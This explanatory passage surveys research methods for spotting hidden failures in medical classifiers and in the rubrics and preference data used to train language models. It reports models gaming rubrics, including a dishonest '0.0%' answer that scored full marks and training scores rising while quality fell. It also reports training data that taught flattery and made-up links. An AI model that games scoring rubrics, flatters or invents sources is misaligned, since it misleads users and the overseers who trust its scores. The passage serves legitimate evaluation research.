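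In the first method, *schema completion*, experts list the subtypes in advance and label the test images. A model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Like a contrast pair, schema completion depends on someone thinking of the subtype.

In *error auditing*, someone reads the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern. A radiologist auditing a model that detects collapsed lungs noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain treats a collapsed lung, so patients without one are untreated and their lives may be at risk. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain. The model had a 94% chance of ranking one of these above an image without a collapsed lung, compared with 77% for a collapsed lung with no drain. The overall figure was 87%, which hid the model's weaker performance on the patients who most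 needed help.

The third technique is *algorithmic measurement*, in which a program groups images that the model represents similarly, and people inspect the groups with the most errors. For collapsed lungs, only 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a person comparing the groups might well have spotted the pattern. The program failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model was much worse at detecting degenerative joint disease than other abnormalities, but the disease made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, a difference that few people would notice.

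In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) extended the grouping technique and used the groups in training. They found that standard methods often overlooked small groups, which were frequently the ones the model got wrong. They therefore had the program split the images more finely and discard groups that looked spurious, then trained a new model to do as well as possible on its worst group. This cut the average error rate on the worst real subtype by 22%. A method given the true subtypes cut it by 51%, so the program achieved a fair part of the benefit without anyone labelling the subtypes.

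Sohoni and colleagues point out that if a model represents two subtypes identically, no program can use its internal activity to tell them apart, but the model must then perform equally well on both. That is reassuring when looking for uneven accuracy, but much less so when looking for an erased moral distinction, which may produce no errors at all. For example, reasoned warnings and stock sentences both advise seeing a doctor, so a perfect classifier for that criterion would be right about both. Developers using these methods on a merged group should compare the subgroups by people's ratings of whole cases, because error rates won't show the difference.

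### What preference data teaches

Nobody can read the hundreds of thousands of pairs in a preference dataset to see what the chosen answers have in common. A *sparse autoencoder* can help. This second, smaller program re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as refusing a request or writing in bold.

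In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used this tool to predict what a dataset would teach before training on it. They ran the chosen and rejected answers through the model, grouped features that tended to appear together, and looked for groups that were more active in the chosen answers on some topics than on others. They kept only differences that had the same direction in both halves of the data, to discard chance results. Another language model then described the groups in words.

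Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a widely used public dataset called Dolci. Earlier studies had used similar tools to describe datasets, but Bhalla's team checked their own descriptions against what training changed. Predictions about features across the whole dataset explained about 90% of the variation in how much those features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

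The audit found that Dolci taught the model to comply with some unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer of them after training. It also found small sets of prompts that taught the model to flatter people with speculative ideas about physics, write questionable fan fiction, and add links to answers on sensitive topics. When the researchers checked the links, almost all were made up. An average helpfulness score might not have revealed any of this.

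Lessons in the data were easier to find than to remove. The best correction reduced each of four narrow behaviours on average, but only the fall in made-up links was statistically significant. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the other three are connected to broader habits that the model also learns from the data.

This method finds features that the data wrongly rewards. When a distinction has been erased, the data fails to reward a feature that should matter, so that feature appears equally often in chosen and rejected answers. To find erased distinctions, developers could list the features that fit this pattern but vary a lot between answers, and ask people whether any of them should matter. The list would probably be long and mostly trivial, and it would contain only concepts that the model represents and the autoencoder happens to separate.

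Developers can examine a scoring model in much the same way. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one with a feature that responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Finding such a feature is some evidence that the scores take privacy into account. Not finding one is weaker evidence that they don't, because the tool may have missed it.

### Asking about features that vary

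Sometimes people show a system what to do instead of grading it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes near a laptop on some attempts and far from it on others. The robot can't infer from these attempts whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

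Their method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. If the cup's tilt stays within two degrees but its distance from the laptop ranges from 5 to 60 centimetres, the person probably wasn't attending to the distance. Different features naturally vary by different amounts, so the researchers first simulate demonstrations by people who do and don't attend to each one. The robot then works out which features the person most likely neglected, names the one it is uncertain about, and asks for more demonstrations.

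In simulations with one neglected feature, this method recovered what the person wanted faster than asking about features at random. With two neglected features, the size of the advantage depended on which features they were. In a study with 12 people and a real robot, new demonstrations improved what the robot learned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it named the neglected feature. When it asked for more demonstrations without saying why, the result got worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour was no better. The robot always named the right feature, so the study shows that a specific question helps people but doesn't show that the robot can work out what to ask.

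The same idea could apply to written answers. If doctors write 20 model answers and all 20 recommend seeing a doctor, but only nine say how soon to go, a developer should ask whether the timing matters. But the method can only find neglected features that are on its list of candidates. Merker and colleagues use a language model to remove irrelevant features from that list, and the model could also remove one that people care about. If the doctors never mention timing and nobody puts it on the list, the method will not identify it as something to ask about.

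### Searching for bad answers that score well

Developers can also imitate training by searching for answers that score highly on a draft rubric, then checking whether those answers are good. This requires a way to write or select high-scoring answers and an independent way to recognize bad ones.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) applied this test to rubrics written by language models. Each task provides a few documents and asks for a conclusion that they don't support. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents report no trials of prevention. The model-written rubric gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant that the drug never worked. Another model, instructed to score as highly as possible, gave that answer and earned 100 points out of 100, while an honest answer explaining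 that the documents give no such probability earned 36.

A rubric failed the test if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed, depending on which of 11 models had written them. When three of the models were told to reward faithful use of the evidence, 22% to 49% of their rubrics for 45 of the hardest tasks still failed. Rubrics based directly on a written list of what an honest answer to each task may and may not claim did not fail in any of 45 attempts to exploit them. The failures were therefore avoidable, but someone first had to work out what honesty required in each case.

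The measured rate depends heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. When the researchers kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only that model, the share of exploited rubrics rose from 33% to 76%. Chance also affects the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 tasks some of its rubrics failed while others passed, so one failed attack is poor evidence that a rubric is safe.

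*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that repairs rubrics by attacking them. The system writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer says Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a judge model confirms the defect, the system revises the rubric until the answer loses points, then attacks again. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

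To measure the improvement, the researchers counted how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Averaged over nine tests, this rate rose from 70.1% for the original rubrics to 77.1% for the repaired ones. It was 71.7% when the system only described possible defects and didn't write a bad answer, so asking a model to criticize its own rubric works much less well than also having it write a bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew (from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark), which suggests that much of the benefit came from making vague criteria more exact.

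In the main experiment, the same language model wrote the rubrics, attacked them, confirmed the defects and approved the repairs, so a defect that it doesn't detect passes every stage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric. For moral distinctions, it would be safer if people read at least some of the successful attacks and some that the judge classified as harmless.

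### Adding criteria as the model changes

No search before training can produce every answer the model will learn to give, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to each prompt. One answer in every pair comes from the model in training, and the other from an earlier version. The comparing model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns the useful ones into weighted criteria, and removes duplicates.

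They give a mathematical reason for doing this. Suppose the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. The error in the direction of each training step is then at most

G × (total weight of the missing criteria),

where G measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its parameters. Each missing criterion that developers add lowers this limit. But nobody can calculate the limit in practice, because that would require knowing the weights of the criteria that are missing.

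In experiments with a small model, training with fixed human-written rubrics produced a win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval, a test that compares answers to everyday requests. Adding criteria during training raised the win rate to 55.0%. Writing the new criteria from single answers instead of pairs gave 48.1%, which suggests that comparing two answers makes a missing quality easier to see. Many of the new criteria concerned evidence, practicality or attempts to game the rubric.

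The choice of earlier version affects what the comparison can reveal. The researchers tried both the original model and the version from just before the current step, and the more recent version did slightly better on most tests. But if stock sentences gradually replace reasoned warnings, neighbouring versions will look almost the same, whereas a comparison with the original model would show the whole change. In either case, a language model selects which differences to reward, so the rubric includes preferences that nobody chose.

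### Combining the methods

The methods work best when the ones that take the least effort come first and people stay involved wherever someone has to decide what matters. Here is how a team might apply them to the invented medical rubric.

1. *Read before writing.* Doctors and patients grade 50 answers without a rubric and explain each rejection. The team turns their reasons into criteria, including "advises seeing a doctor", and the graders then go back over the earliest answers in case their standards have changed.

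2. *Write contrast pairs.* For each criterion, someone writes an answer that serves its purpose and one that only appears to. The team discovers that advice to see a doctor "if you feel like it" passes, and rewords the criterion. Nobody thinks of the stock sentence.

3. *Rate answers with equal scores.* Two doctors rate each of 100 answers that the rubric scores the same. Both accept 65, both reject 17, and they disagree about 18. With 26% of all the ratings being rejections, chance alone would lead both to reject only about seven.

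4. *Find out why.* The team reads the 17 answers, with a program grouping similar ones, and asks the doctors for their reasons. About 16 end with the stock sentence. The doctors say that patients need to know which symptom is worrying and how soon to act. That reason applies to every patient, so the team adds it to the rubric. If the doctors had been reacting to an informal dialect, the team would have left the rubric alone.

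5. *Attack the new rubric.* A program generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, and another model tries to write bad answers that get full marks. Many of the winners now tell people with mild colds to go to hospital at once, which names a symptom and says how soon to act. The team changes the criterion to require that the urgency match the symptoms, and attacks again until several rounds in a row find nothing serious.

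6. *Train in short stages.* After each stage, the team compares new answers with old ones, adds any criterion that people can justify, and repeats the attack.

The last step needs a rule for when to stop, and that rule can't be based on the training score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and had two judge models grade its answers to new questions every 20 steps. One was the cheap judge used in training, and the other was stronger and cost 20 times as much. Both scores rose at first. At about step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising and eventually reached 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

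Randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them, reduced the fall in science but didn't prevent it. The stronger judge also worked from written criteria, so on the medical questions it could detect something the training rubrics omitted only if the physicians' rubrics included it.

A better rule for the medical team would have people judge answers without a rubric. At each check, they compare the new model's answers to 200 questions with those of the best version so far, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the new answers in fewer than 43% of pairs, the team stops training, goes back to the best version and reads the answers that lost. Comparing only with the original model could miss a decline, because a model that had improved a great deal could lose most of that gain and still be better than the original.

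If the two versions are equally good, this rule stops training by chance at about one check in 50, which means it stops about a third of runs with 20 independent checks. A false alarm takes some reading time, which is acceptable. The first few checks should come early, since most of the damage in the triage experiment happened in the first 50 steps.

An average preference can hide rare but serious harm, so the team also needs a separate set of urgent cases. The team should stop if doctors find that the new answers omit or bury urgent advice that the old ones gave clearly. Even if doctors find no dangerous answers in 200 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 in every million people who ask about something urgent.

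### Differences that leave no trace

All of these methods depend on a person or model responding differently to two cases. A rater has to prefer one, an affected person has to object, or a model has to represent them differently and someone has to ask about the difference. If no rater, affected person or model distinguishes the cases, the difference won't appear in the ratings, preference data, demonstrations or attack results, and collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal it.

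The hospital algorithm could miss patients in this way even if it predicted illness instead of cost. A chronic condition appears in the insurance records only if someone has diagnosed it. A patient who had never managed to see a doctor, and who thought constant tiredness was a normal part of getting older, would look healthy in the records, both to the algorithm and to anyone auditing it.
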